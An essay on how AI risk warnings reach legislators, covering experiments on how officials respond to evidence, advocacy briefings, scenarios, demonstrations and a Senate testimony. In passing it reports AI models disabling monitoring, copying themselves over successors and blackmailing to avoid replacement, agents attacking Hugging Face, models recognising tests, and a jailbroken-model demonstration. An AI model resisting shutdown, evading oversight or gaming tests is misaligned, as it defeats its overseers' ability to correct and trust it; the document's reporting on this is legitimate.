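A warning has to pass every step, so it can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest step. Suppose a warning has a 70 percent chance of passing each of the first three steps, which are being noticed, being believed and seeming important, but a convinced official has only a 10 percent chance of acting. The overall chance of action is about 3 percent, and making the first three steps certain would raise it to only 10 percent. Better evidence about the speed of AI progress mostly helps officials believe the warning, and does little for a legislator who is already worried but has no bill to support.

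According to the concluding chapter, six factors most affected how the conflict warnings fared. Four were how hard the conflict was to diagnose, how much a government had at stake in the country, how many other problems were competing for attention, and which policies officials already preferred. The other two were the need for capable and credible warners inside government, and for a small group of highly capable and credible people outside it to take up the cause.

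In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) writes that the most effective warners tended to know the decision-makers personally and have a good record of past analysis. They also understood the decision-makers' priorities, broadly shared their political outlook, and were willing to take professional risks. One of the most successful warnings that he and his colleagues found described the humanitarian suffering in a conflict, but also explained how the conflict would matter to evangelical Christians and could cost the government votes.

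These conclusions come from case studies, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Officials may listen to warners who share their outlook because they already partly agree with them. The criteria are still useful for judging the one-sentence statement on extinction that AI researchers and company heads signed in 2023. It is clearly not routine reporting, so it avoids the most common fault of the conflict warnings. But it gives no probability or date and proposes no specific action. It can get a politician's attention, but someone has to supply the rest of the argument in a briefing.

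### The coronavirus warnings of early 2020

Meyer wrote his article in June 2020, when critics were accusing the American and British governments of ignoring warnings about Covid-19. He saw the same pattern as in his conflict cases, with failures at several steps.

In the United States, some officials seem to have disbelieved early warnings because they suspected the people giving them of political bias against China. Meyer thinks such suspicion is normal. Senior officials hear warnings constantly, usually together with a request for money, and have learned to look for what the person giving the warning stands to gain. Experts rarely encounter warnings in their own work and are used to judging a claim by its method and evidence.

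In Britain the experts had better access, but some did not warn forcefully. Meyer cites an epidemiologist who was content to be "heard and understood" and did not press for action. Another scientist, Jonathan Ball, said afterwards that perhaps some of them should have gone on television and told people to be "petrified", but they had not thought this constructive at the time.

British officials also relied on the wrong comparison. Their plans assumed an influenza epidemic, and many remembered being criticised for overreacting to the mild swine flu of 2009. Leaders in many Asian countries had experienced more dangerous viruses and planned for those. Meyer therefore advises warners to find out which past event officials are using as a guide and to explain exactly how the new threat differs from it.

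A model from Imperial College London finally had a large effect. Meyer attributes this partly to officials' trust in the method and partly to the form of the results, which showed how death rates might develop under each policy the government was considering, so officials could see how to use them. But at first officials had barely studied lockdowns like those in China and Italy, because these seemed inconceivable in Britain. People who warn of a catastrophe may leave out the measure that would work if they recommend only what seems politically possible, but they may lose their credibility if they recommend something that seems impossible. People who ask legislators for a pause in AI development face the same dilemma.

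Meyer relied on early press investigations, which were as prone to hindsight as the accounts of Rwanda. He also accepts that unreceptive leaders may be the main reason warnings fail, and recommends "a healthy dose of scepticism" when leaders say that nobody told them clearly enough. His work shows that bad warnings are common, but not whether good ones usually succeed. Experiments can test that more easily.

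### Do officials change their minds?

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested this on 690 American state and local policymakers, including some legislative staffers, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. He chose three contested policies and cited an expert finding on each: needle exchanges do not increase drug use, genetically modified food is safe to eat, and rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing. Democrats tend to welcome the finding about needle exchanges, and Republicans the one about rent control.

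Lee randomly chose some of the policymakers to read one sentence saying that experts at several universities had studied the question and reached this conclusion. He then asked all the policymakers what share of the relevant experts held that view, and whether they themselves supported the policy. The table shows the average shift towards the experts as a percentage of the answer scale. For comparison, it also shows the gap between the two parties' policy positions among those who had not read the sentence.

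| Issue | Shift in beliefs about what experts think | Shift in own policy position | Difference between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 10% | 4% (could be chance) | 29% |
| Genetically modified food | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| Rent control | 14% | 9% | 29% |

The larger shifts in policy position are about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is a good result for one sentence, but the parties differ by much more than that on needle exchanges and rent control. The policymakers also learned what experts thought about needle exchanges without clearly changing their own position, so at least some of them must have accepted the information but given more weight to something else.

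Lee found no clear sign that policymakers resisted unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence, but he is more cautious in his online appendix. Many members of the party that liked a finding already agreed with it as strongly as the scale allowed, so they could not register any further agreement, and this could have hidden a partisan bias. When he counted only whether people ended up on the experts' side, the rent control message persuaded significantly more Republicans than Democrats. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reran the analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and found the published results almost perfectly reproducible, which rules out errors in the calculations but does not test new officials.

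In a later experiment, the political communication scholar Daniel Bergan and three colleagues showed 232 elected local officials real evidence on policies such as cash assistance and "stand your ground" self-defence laws. Some read strong evidence from several large studies, and others read weak evidence, such as one small study or a local news story. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports that strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it. Bergan and his colleagues warn that partisan pressure may be stronger in high-profile national debates.

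Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021), in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, surveyed officials and the public and found that officials had more accurate beliefs about political facts, but that Democratic and Republican officials disagreed about those facts as much as ordinary partisans did. Officials can therefore respond to new evidence and remain far apart, because they start far apart and move by similar amounts.

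### Good news and wide margins of error

Most evidence about AI is uncertain, so it is important to know whether officials take uncertainty into account. The standard for doing this correctly is Bayes' rule, which sets out how far new evidence should change a belief. In a simple case,

$$\text{new belief} = \text{old belief} + k \times (\text{finding} - \text{old belief}), \qquad k = \frac{v_0}{v_0 + v_1}$$

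where *v*₀ is the variance of the old belief, a measure of how unsure the person was, and *v*₁ is the variance of the finding. If *k* is 0, the person ignores the finding, and if it is 1, the person adopts it completely.

Suppose an official believes that a programme raises school enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 5. If the study's estimate is as uncertain as the official's belief, *k* is one half and the official should move halfway, to 3.5. If the study's margin of error is three times as wide, its variance is nine times as large, so *k* is one tenth and the official should move only a tenth of the way, to 2.3. An official with variance neglect reacts to a study's headline estimate and gives too little weight to its uncertainty, so their answers in the two cases would be closer together, perhaps 3.2 and 2.8.

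Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked for variance neglect among 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff from around the world, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. They asked each person how much a hypothetical programme would raise enrolment, and had them answer by assigning probabilities to a range of results. Then they showed each person invented results better or worse than that person's estimate, with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none, and asked for a new estimate.

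The policymakers began with higher hopes for the programmes than the researchers had, and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the subject. The whole group then gave more weight to good news than to bad. Good news raised *k* by 0.17 when Vivalt and Coville left out only the most extreme answers. They also found weaker signs of variance neglect, which reached statistical significance in only one of the three main tests. The policymakers were not measurably more biased than the researchers.

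Vivalt and Coville simulated how these biases could combine in a typical participant who reads six new studies. This person would expect the programme to work about 9 percent better than the evidence justified, and the range they were 95 percent sure contained the true effect would be 31 percent too narrow. The simulation depends on noisy data. Only 55 percent of the estimates of *k* fell in the sensible range between 0 and 1, so some participants probably misunderstood the exercise or had trouble with the answer sliders.

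The experiment also suggests two better ways to present uncertainty. People responded more appropriately when they saw the number of people in a study instead of the equivalent margin of error, and they responded more to new information when they saw more of the distribution of results. In an earlier summary, *Variance neglect*, Vivalt advises people with bad news to "come bearing a lot of data".

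In another part of the experiment, participants divided real money among cash transfers to families, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide margins of error for the cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less to the transfers and 5.7 points more to research, so they did notice the uncertainty. An AI advocate who stresses how little anyone knows may likewise lead a legislature to open an inquiry.

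*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested how Brazilian local politicians respond to research findings. The study recruited 764 officials from 579 municipalities, about half of them mayors, and asked how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills. The officials could then bid to see the result of a real study, using lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. Their average bid was worth about $36, although 80 to 90 percent of them received the result whatever they bid. After seeing the result, officials moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further if the study was large. They still seemed to respond less to sample size than Bayes' rule would require, and about a quarter did not change their estimate.

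Hjort and colleagues found little evidence that officials gave good news more weight, but they warn that their estimates on this point were imprecise, so the two studies may not conflict. Officials probably underuse information about uncertainty, but it remains doubtful whether they generally discount bad news.

### Climate forecasts in Paris

Those experiments dealt with programmes that researchers had already measured somewhere. A study of climate negotiators is closer to the case of AI because it used forecasts instead of measured results. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations.

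Bosetti and colleagues asked each person how likely it was that warming by 2100 would be less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C, or more than 4°C if countries carried out their current pledges. They then described a particular path of future emissions and showed each person the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it, in one of three chart formats, chosen at random. After seeing the chart, participants gave new probabilities for that path. A few months later, the researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with 113 business students who had spent months preparing for a mock climate negotiation.

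The policymakers stayed closer to their first estimates than the students did, although both groups had started from similar ones. Bosetti and colleagues found that the policymakers moved further from their first estimates when a chart showed the individual models' estimates as well as the overall range. The format made no difference to the students, so tests on students may be a poor guide to which charts work on officials.

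The inertia may be rational. A negotiator may know of reasons to distrust the models or may have defended a national position for years, while the students were only playing a part. Few people in either group were comfortable with probabilities. Only 18 percent of respondents gave four probabilities that added up to 100 percent, and earlier studies found similar mistakes among doctors, lawyers and options traders. An advocate who asks a legislator to weigh a 10 percent chance of catastrophe cannot assume the legislator will use the number consistently.

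### From belief to policy

All of these studies measured answers on a form. Hjort and colleagues also ran a larger experiment to see whether research changes what governments do, using 1,818 mayors at a national convention in Brasília in 2016. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Attendees received a printed summary at the end. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in the mayors' municipalities whether the municipality was sending such letters.

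About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities used the letters, and attending raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all the invited mayors, the increase was about 4 points. That is still impressive for less than an hour of a mayor's time, and the effect lasted more than a year.

The conditions were unusually favourable. The letters are cheap and bring in revenue. A Brazilian mayor can order them without persuading many other people, and the invitation came from an association that mayors trust. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well.

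Another experiment resembles AI advocacy more closely because it took place in a legislature. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) reports that the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed American state legislators on pending bills. Those briefed became more likely to co-sponsor the bill, and so did the legislators who shared an office with them. The same programme features research by Christian Fong, which found that when legislators join a new committee mid-term, the colleagues they usually work with start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. Both results suggest that legislators who cannot study every subject copy colleagues who seem to know about it, so persuading one well-placed legislator may achieve as much as several briefings.

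Co-sponsorship is a modest achievement, however. A legislator can add their name to a bill with little effort or risk, and many bills with co-sponsors never become law.

### Local officials' views on AI in 2022 and 2023

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials in American counties, cities and townships. In spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, 524 officials responded, and 504 responded in spring 2023. The results are now a historical baseline, because the best AI models could do far less then than in 2026.

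| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 25-point rise among Republicans is large compared with the shifts in the experiments. Seeing a new technology may persuade officials more than reading about it, but the surveys cannot establish this because they had no comparison group and much else happened that year, including the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause.

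Most officials expected AI to bring more surveillance (83 percent), more misinformation (69 percent) and more political polarisation (59 percent). Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about the effects of AI but disagreed more about policy. Seventy-two percent of officials thought that rules to make deployed AI systems safe, robust and fair would be beneficial, but that description would cover many laws that have little to do with loss of control. Only 30 percent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52 percent did not. Feeling uninformed probably makes officials more willing to accept a briefing, but it may also make them defer to whoever briefs them first.

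### What carries over to AI

Some of the evidence in AI warnings is of the kind that these experiments tested. METR's measurements of time horizons come from a known number of tasks and have margins of error, which officials seem likely to neglect. A legislator who remembers METR's early 2026 estimate of 12 hours for one model, but forgets the error range of 5.3 to 66 hours, may be too impressed by the next estimate if it is higher and too reassured if it is lower. Variance neglect helps whoever has the most striking number, including a company with a single study that makes AI look safe. Vivalt and Coville's findings suggest that advocates can reduce the problem by saying how many tasks and models a result is based on.

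That remedy is not available for the probability of a catastrophe, because there is no sample of past catastrophes from which to calculate *v*₁ in Bayes' rule. Legislators have to decide how much to trust the forecaster, and the experiments provide little guidance because they mostly attributed their evidence to neutral researchers. Lee's sentence worked by giving policymakers the conclusion experts had reached. Experts disagree about AI, so an honest summary of their views may well have a smaller effect.

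The Paris study suggests showing legislators the individual forecasts that make up a range. An advocate could list the forecasts from Kokotajlo, Redwood Research and Jack Clark for automated AI research by the end of 2028, instead of saying that forecasts run from under 30 to over 60 percent. This might be more persuasive, as it was with the climate models. But climate models rest on shared physical laws, and scientists can check them against past temperatures. Legislators who see three such different guesses about AI may reasonably decide that nobody knows.

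Evidence about danger is weak in a different way, because much of it consists of single incidents and small laboratory experiments. These look more like the weak evidence in Bergan's study than the strong. If officials treat them the same way, one alarming story will change few minds, and advocates would do better to collect many cases and show what they have in common. However, concern rose after ChatGPT, and that single event, which everyone could see for themselves, may have done more to raise it than any collection of studies. The two findings are compatible if people discount advocates' stories more than events they experience directly.

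The findings on policy are more encouraging for modest proposals than for ambitious ones. Brazilian mayors adopted a cheap measure that was within their power, and American legislators co-sponsored bills that already existed. Asking a legislator to sponsor a reporting law for AI is fairly similar. Asking for a pause in AI development is different because a pause would be expensive, an ordinary legislator could not bring it about, and powerful companies would oppose it. None of these experiments tested a demand of that kind, a warning of an unprecedented disaster, or a briefing that opponents countered with their own a week later.

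Advocates could test some of this themselves. A campaign that cannot brief every legislator within a month could choose at random whom to brief first, then compare the two groups' public statements and sponsorships before briefing the rest. Counting how many legislators sign up after a briefing cannot replace this test, because some would have signed anyway and those who agree to a meeting are likely to be more sympathetic from the start. The comparison would have to be quick, though, since Zelizer's results suggest that briefed legislators soon influence colleagues who are still waiting.

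## How the case is put to legislators

Advocates make their case through private briefings, graphs, fictional scenarios, role-playing exercises, live demonstrations and testimony. Each method conveys part of the argument, and legislators have to imagine the rest.

### A briefing, step by step

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Between late 2024 and May 2025, its staff met more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez explains how she ran these meetings.

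García Martínez got many of her meetings through cold emails, which worked better than she expected. She had first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but that was slow. She offered a 45-minute briefing, and if nobody answered she wrote again, because success often depended on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so hardly any office had someone who could research AI. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot.

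She advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and an employee of a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She shows parliamentarians the one-sentence 2023 statement and its signatories, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out the heads of the leading AI companies. Parliamentarians read down the list and sometimes remark on a name they know, such as Bill Gates. Anyone can check that these people signed the statement, which is much easier than checking whether it is true.

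Then she explains why the signatories are worried, partly by saying that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns its abilities from data, and its developers cannot directly see how it works. She prefers short phrases like this because parliamentarians have to defend their position to colleagues and constituents in their own words.

Advocates also compare AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, and drug companies have to run trials before they sell a medicine. If AI is comparable, its developers should also have to demonstrate safety first. A listener who disagrees has to argue that AI is different or that the existing standards are too strict. The comparison is easy to follow, but nobody has a test that would show a superintelligence to be safe, as inspectors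 do for bridges. The same rule could therefore amount to a ban. Many advocates want a ban, but legislators ought to know that the rule could lead to one before they agree to it.

For evidence of loss of control, García Martínez recommends a December 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The researchers gave models a goal and let them find documents revealing that their developers would monitor or replace them. Some models tried to switch off the monitoring or to copy themselves over their replacement. One of the articles she has handed out, from The Times, is headlined "‘Scheming’ ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down". When strongly instructed to put its goal first, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable the monitoring in about 5 percent of runs and to overwrite its successor in about 2 percent, figures the headline leaves out.

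A think tank used a study of "agentic misalignment" in most of its presentations to policymakers, according to *Best practices already exist*. In that study, which Anthropic published in 2025, models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, in as many as 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves. The rate depends heavily on the set-up, so a legislator who hears such a story should ask how often the model behaved that way and what the researchers had told it.

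ControlAI ended its meetings by asking parliamentarians to support a public statement that acknowledged the extinction risk and called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. About a third of those it met agreed. García Martínez gives more weight to this support than to compliments, because politicians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time. In the United States, ControlAI now goes further and asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence.

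This kind of briefing relies mainly on other people's authority to convey danger and includes little about speed. García Martínez's outline has no forecast, no time horizon and no step for explaining how far experts disagree. Some volunteers do bring numbers. The *Cheat Sheet*, a card for Americans who visit their legislators, suggests mentioning a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe" and attributes it to Anthropic's chief executive. The estimate appears without a time period or estimates from anyone else.

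### What the parliamentarians said

One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez found this view fairly common. People judge AI by the version they have tried. She jokes that a robot doing a backflip shows more of what is coming than a polished pitch does.

A parliamentarian assured her that if a company were building something unacceptably risky, "the board will stop it". She suggests asking in response whether boards always prevent harm. That gets the listener to admit that boards can fail, but it isn't evidence about AI companies. A stronger response would cite OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within a week after staff and investors revolted.

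Others despaired because of social media. Governments had failed to get even videos of suicides off the internet, so they doubted that governments could manage something as powerful as advanced AI. García Martínez answers that this is why governments should act before the technology is released, since nobody can uninvent it afterwards. She is right about the timing, but a government that failed to control websites might fail to control AI laboratories too, so an advocate also has to explain how the proposed law would be enforced.

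### Congressional staffers in 2023

In May and June 2023 Akash, an advocate then at the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers. Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a published conversation, describes these meetings. Akash began with cold emails and met people who were eager to ask basic questions. He mostly talked about "global security risks" and his ideas for licensing advanced AI, and included loss of control in a longer list of dangers. The staffers asked about extinction, deepfakes, and how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China.

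Akash had expected ridicule but met very little. Many staffers seemed worried about extinction and glad that someone else was working on it. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing a bill or helping to lead work on someone else's. He counted only about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about the risk and could help advance legislation.

Many of the staffers asked Akash for draft legislation, and he had none. Most of them already believed the warning but lacked a bill. He concluded that people take an advocate more seriously if they can see the idea written up as a short bill. He also said that if he did it again, he would probably put more emphasis on loss of control and superintelligence.

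### Whether to begin with extinction

Advocates disagree about whether to tell legislators about the risk of extinction straight away or to start with harms that are nearer or less contested, such as lost jobs, damage to children or terrorists' use of AI.

Nate Soares, who with Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a leading advocate of speaking bluntly about extinction. He argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that listeners notice when people press a concern they privately consider secondary, and trust them less. He adds that laws against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to introduce politicians to the subject gradually over several years. He also thinks avoiding the subject is unnecessary. At one dinner, he recalls, guests who were worried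 about AI spoke only of terrorists, until an elected official said that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and could arrive within three years.

In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who originated ControlAI's campaign, calls persuasion the easiest step because people naturally want to stay alive. He thinks most politicians have simply never heard the argument. One reader replied that information may be enough to get legislators to sign a vague statement, but that they must really hold the underlying beliefs to pass a law that would cost companies a great deal of money.

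The two camps can read the same event in opposite ways. The California legislature weakened and passed SB 1047, a bill that, roughly speaking, made AI companies file annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) recalls advising the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One drafter concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have passed. Soares concluded that the bill had been too mild to make sense. In his view, politicians took it for regulatory capture, where an industry shapes its own regulation for its benefit, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for an annual report. He accepts that the veto does not settle who is right.

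Advocates can be blunt without being certain, and someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can say so as plainly as Soares says that disaster is almost certain. Soares objects when advocates who think the chance of extinction is substantial argue that even a tiny chance deserves attention. People hear such arguments often and have learned to ignore them. A commenter who does not share Soares's near-certainty agreed that advocates should state their own view without embarrassment, whatever it is.

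Better experiments support the case for starting with nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

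A technology entrepreneur reports a larger trial in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026). The research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index that ran up to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

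These trials studied the public. The entrepreneur accepts that the extinction argument has worked on parliamentarians and objects only to using it to build public pressure, so specifying the audience resolves much of the dispute. The remaining question is whether pressure over nearer harms would produce laws that reduce the risk of catastrophe. The entrepreneur hopes so, because Britain's Online Safety Act grew out of anger over harm to children and now covers much more. But a campaign against data centres may win only limits on data centres, which is why ControlAI refuses to support a moratorium on them.

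Blunt talk of extinction seems less likely to distract people from the harm AI is already doing than critics fear. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open the effect on institutions, which have limited funding and attention. For example, a committee that holds only one AI hearing a year can't hold one on deepfakes if it devotes that hearing to extinction.

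Some advocates mix the approaches. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* tells volunteers to connect the issue to each legislator's committees and existing priorities. The research firm Engagious found in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) that people considered catastrophic risks plausible only after they had heard about a real incident, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Conservatives who heard about present problems and future risks grudgingly accepted regulation.

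Something similar may have happened in the Senate. In September 2026 IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a report that a bipartisan bill was prompted mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction. Yet Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, described the bill as dealing with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor. If both accounts are right, Coxon's blunt warning prompted the bill, and citing more familiar dangers made it easier to defend in public.

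The meetings held so far cannot settle the dispute, because ControlAI had no comparison group that heard a gentler opening, and Akash met different people in another country two years earlier. A campaign that chose the opening for each meeting at random would need about 360 meetings to reliably tell an approach that wins over a third of legislators from one that wins over a fifth. That is a lot, but Andrea Miotti (2026), in the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, counts 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices briefed by March 2026.

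### Trend graphs

A graph of AI progress, such as METR's chart of time horizons, conveys speed better than a briefing does. But the viewer has to grasp exponential growth, which most people underestimate even after a warning.

A chart's scale strongly affects the impression it gives. On an ordinary scale, the early models lie close to the bottom and the latest is far above them, so the most uncertain estimate is also the most striking. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value, steady doubling is a straight line, which may look unremarkable. In 2020 Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans a chart of Covid-19 deaths on one scale or the other. About 84 percent of those who saw the ordinary scale answered a basic question about the chart correctly, compared with 41 percent of those who saw the logarithmic one.

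A presenter can address this by explaining what the line implies. From 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would grow to about 270 hours in a year if it doubled every 3.6 months, or about 90 hours if it doubled every seven months, the older pace. After two years, the first figure would be more than nine times the second. Seeing both figures gives a legislator an idea of how fast the horizon is growing and how little anyone knows about where the trend leads. Neither figure is evidence that the systems would be dangerous.

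### AI 2027

Stories can supply details that graphs leave out. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research during 2027 and soon has a superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, the company and the government keep racing China, and the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and regain control of the AI.

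Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each stage what would plausibly happen next. Several times they reached the end, scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and published separate forecasts of computing power, AI capabilities and security to support it. They wrote the hopeful ending last, from roughly the same premises.

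The best-known official to have read *AI 2027* is Vice President J.D. Vance, who mentioned it in an interview with The New York Times in May 2025. The interviewer asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. As Soares observes in *A case for courage*, Vance was at least treating AI as more than an ordinary industry. But he had taken in the scenario's arms race as well as its danger, and a reader can conclude from the arms race that stopping is impossible.

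A scenario conveys speed well, because the reader sees decisions pile up month by month, but it conveys uncertainty badly. AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely single year for the key events but put the chance that they would come later at more than 50 percent, which readers can't tell from the title. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole story has a chance of about 11 percent. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a break following a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason, even though the second possibility includes the first.

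Fiction has prompted a president to act before. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether it could really happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, the general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought, and 15 months after that Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The general could find out because the computers already existed. An official who reads *AI 2027* can check whether AI agents have escaped from tests, but cannot inspect a superintelligence, because none exists yet.

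### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants act out a crisis instead of reading about one. In a typical AI version, about a dozen people play roles such as the American president, the Chinese government, the head of an AI company and the AI itself. In each round, an organiser tells them what the AI can do, and they decide how to respond. Players experience how little time they would have, because the AI's capabilities advance again before they finish reacting to the last development.

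However, the organiser decides how fast the AI in the game improves, so the game cannot be evidence that real AI will improve that fast. The results also cannot be used to estimate the probability of a real disaster. If 15 games out of 25 end in disaster, that shows how the players behaved under those rules.

Dark Winter, a public health exercise, shows the promise and difficulty of using simulations to persuade legislators. In June 2001 the former senator Sam Nunn played the president in this simulated smallpox attack on the United States, and he testified to Congress about it the next month. By the end of the year the government had ordered enough vaccine for every American, but the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters had happened in between and probably mattered more. Critics also objected that the designers had assumed each patient would infect ten others, a high figure by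 historical standards.

### Live demonstrations

Demonstrations answer the "chicken recipes" objection directly, because legislators can see what a system can do and question it themselves. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy brought research groups from 14 universities to a House office building, where they showed AI tools that could assist with dangerous biology, fake people's voices and misrepresent military activity. Many staffers came, but the center's press release, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress*, names only one member of Congress who did, Bill Foster. The center was confident that the event would help motivate legislation, but the press release offers no evidence that it did.

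In April 2026 government-funded counterterrorism researchers held a closed session for all House members, who tried AI models with their safeguards removed. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*, reports that the researchers had asked an ordinary model and an altered one for the same help with an attack. The ordinary model refused and the altered one complied. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican committee chairman, asked his own question about a crime against a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds". Another Republican, August Pfluger, called it "really scary".

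The comparison was well designed because it showed exactly what the safeguards do. It did not show whether the answers would work, or whether they gave a criminal more than an ordinary web search would. Few legislators could judge that for themselves, especially for weapons. The session also dealt with people misusing AI, which legislators might address with rules on altered models and on who can get them. A member could leave the room alarmed about AI without having thought about loss of control, a different problem in which a model disobeys its developer.

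### Five minutes before the Senate

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo had five minutes to address a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He began with his old job forecasting AI at OpenAI and his reasons for resigning, rather than with extinction. He then told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence by automating their own research.

He gave only one probability, the 50 percent chance of automated research by the end of 2028, and called it a personal guess. He gave no probability for a catastrophe, but he described putting AI in charge of building more AI as "a recipe for disaster", so a senator could easily mistake the 50 percent for the chance of disaster.

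He used the Hugging Face attack as his example. About a thousand AI agents had taken part, and automated research might involve groups hundreds of times larger. People would then resemble the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs, and would depend on the AIs' own explanations of what was going on. The comparison suits politicians, who also rely on summaries other people write.

Kokotajlo then explained why good test results might not be reassuring. The agents in the attack had apparently scored reasonably well on tests of their behaviour. He said models are getting better at recognising tests. Developers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking from the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but he expects this written reasoning to become less informative. Models that are very good at hacking might also tamper with the evidence. This is the hardest part of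 the argument to convey. It is also risky, because a sceptic who hears that bad results are alarming and good ones are meaningless may ask what result would be reassuring.

He wanted far more transparency, and complained that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on the premises. He also wanted the companies to move computing power from AI research to other uses, such as safety work and serving customers. He said they spend about half of it on AI research, and suggested 10 percent as an example.

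A staffer with no technical training could check some of this in an afternoon.

| Claim in the testimony | How a non-specialist could check it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Read OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 |
| METR had six days and could examine only one incident | Ask METR and OpenAI for the terms of access |
| An OpenAI researcher admits that he barely looks at raw code | Read the researcher's published statement |
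| Models increasingly recognise tests | Compare the International AI Safety Report with the companies' own reports |
| The companies spend about half their computing power on AI research | Ask the companies, since outsiders can only estimate it |
| There is a 50 percent chance of automated research by the end of 2028 | Compare it with other forecasts, but nobody can verify it |

Some of this had already reached the Senate. Three weeks earlier, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) had published a letter to OpenAI citing reports that the company had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model was harder to audit. The letter does not independently confirm those reports.

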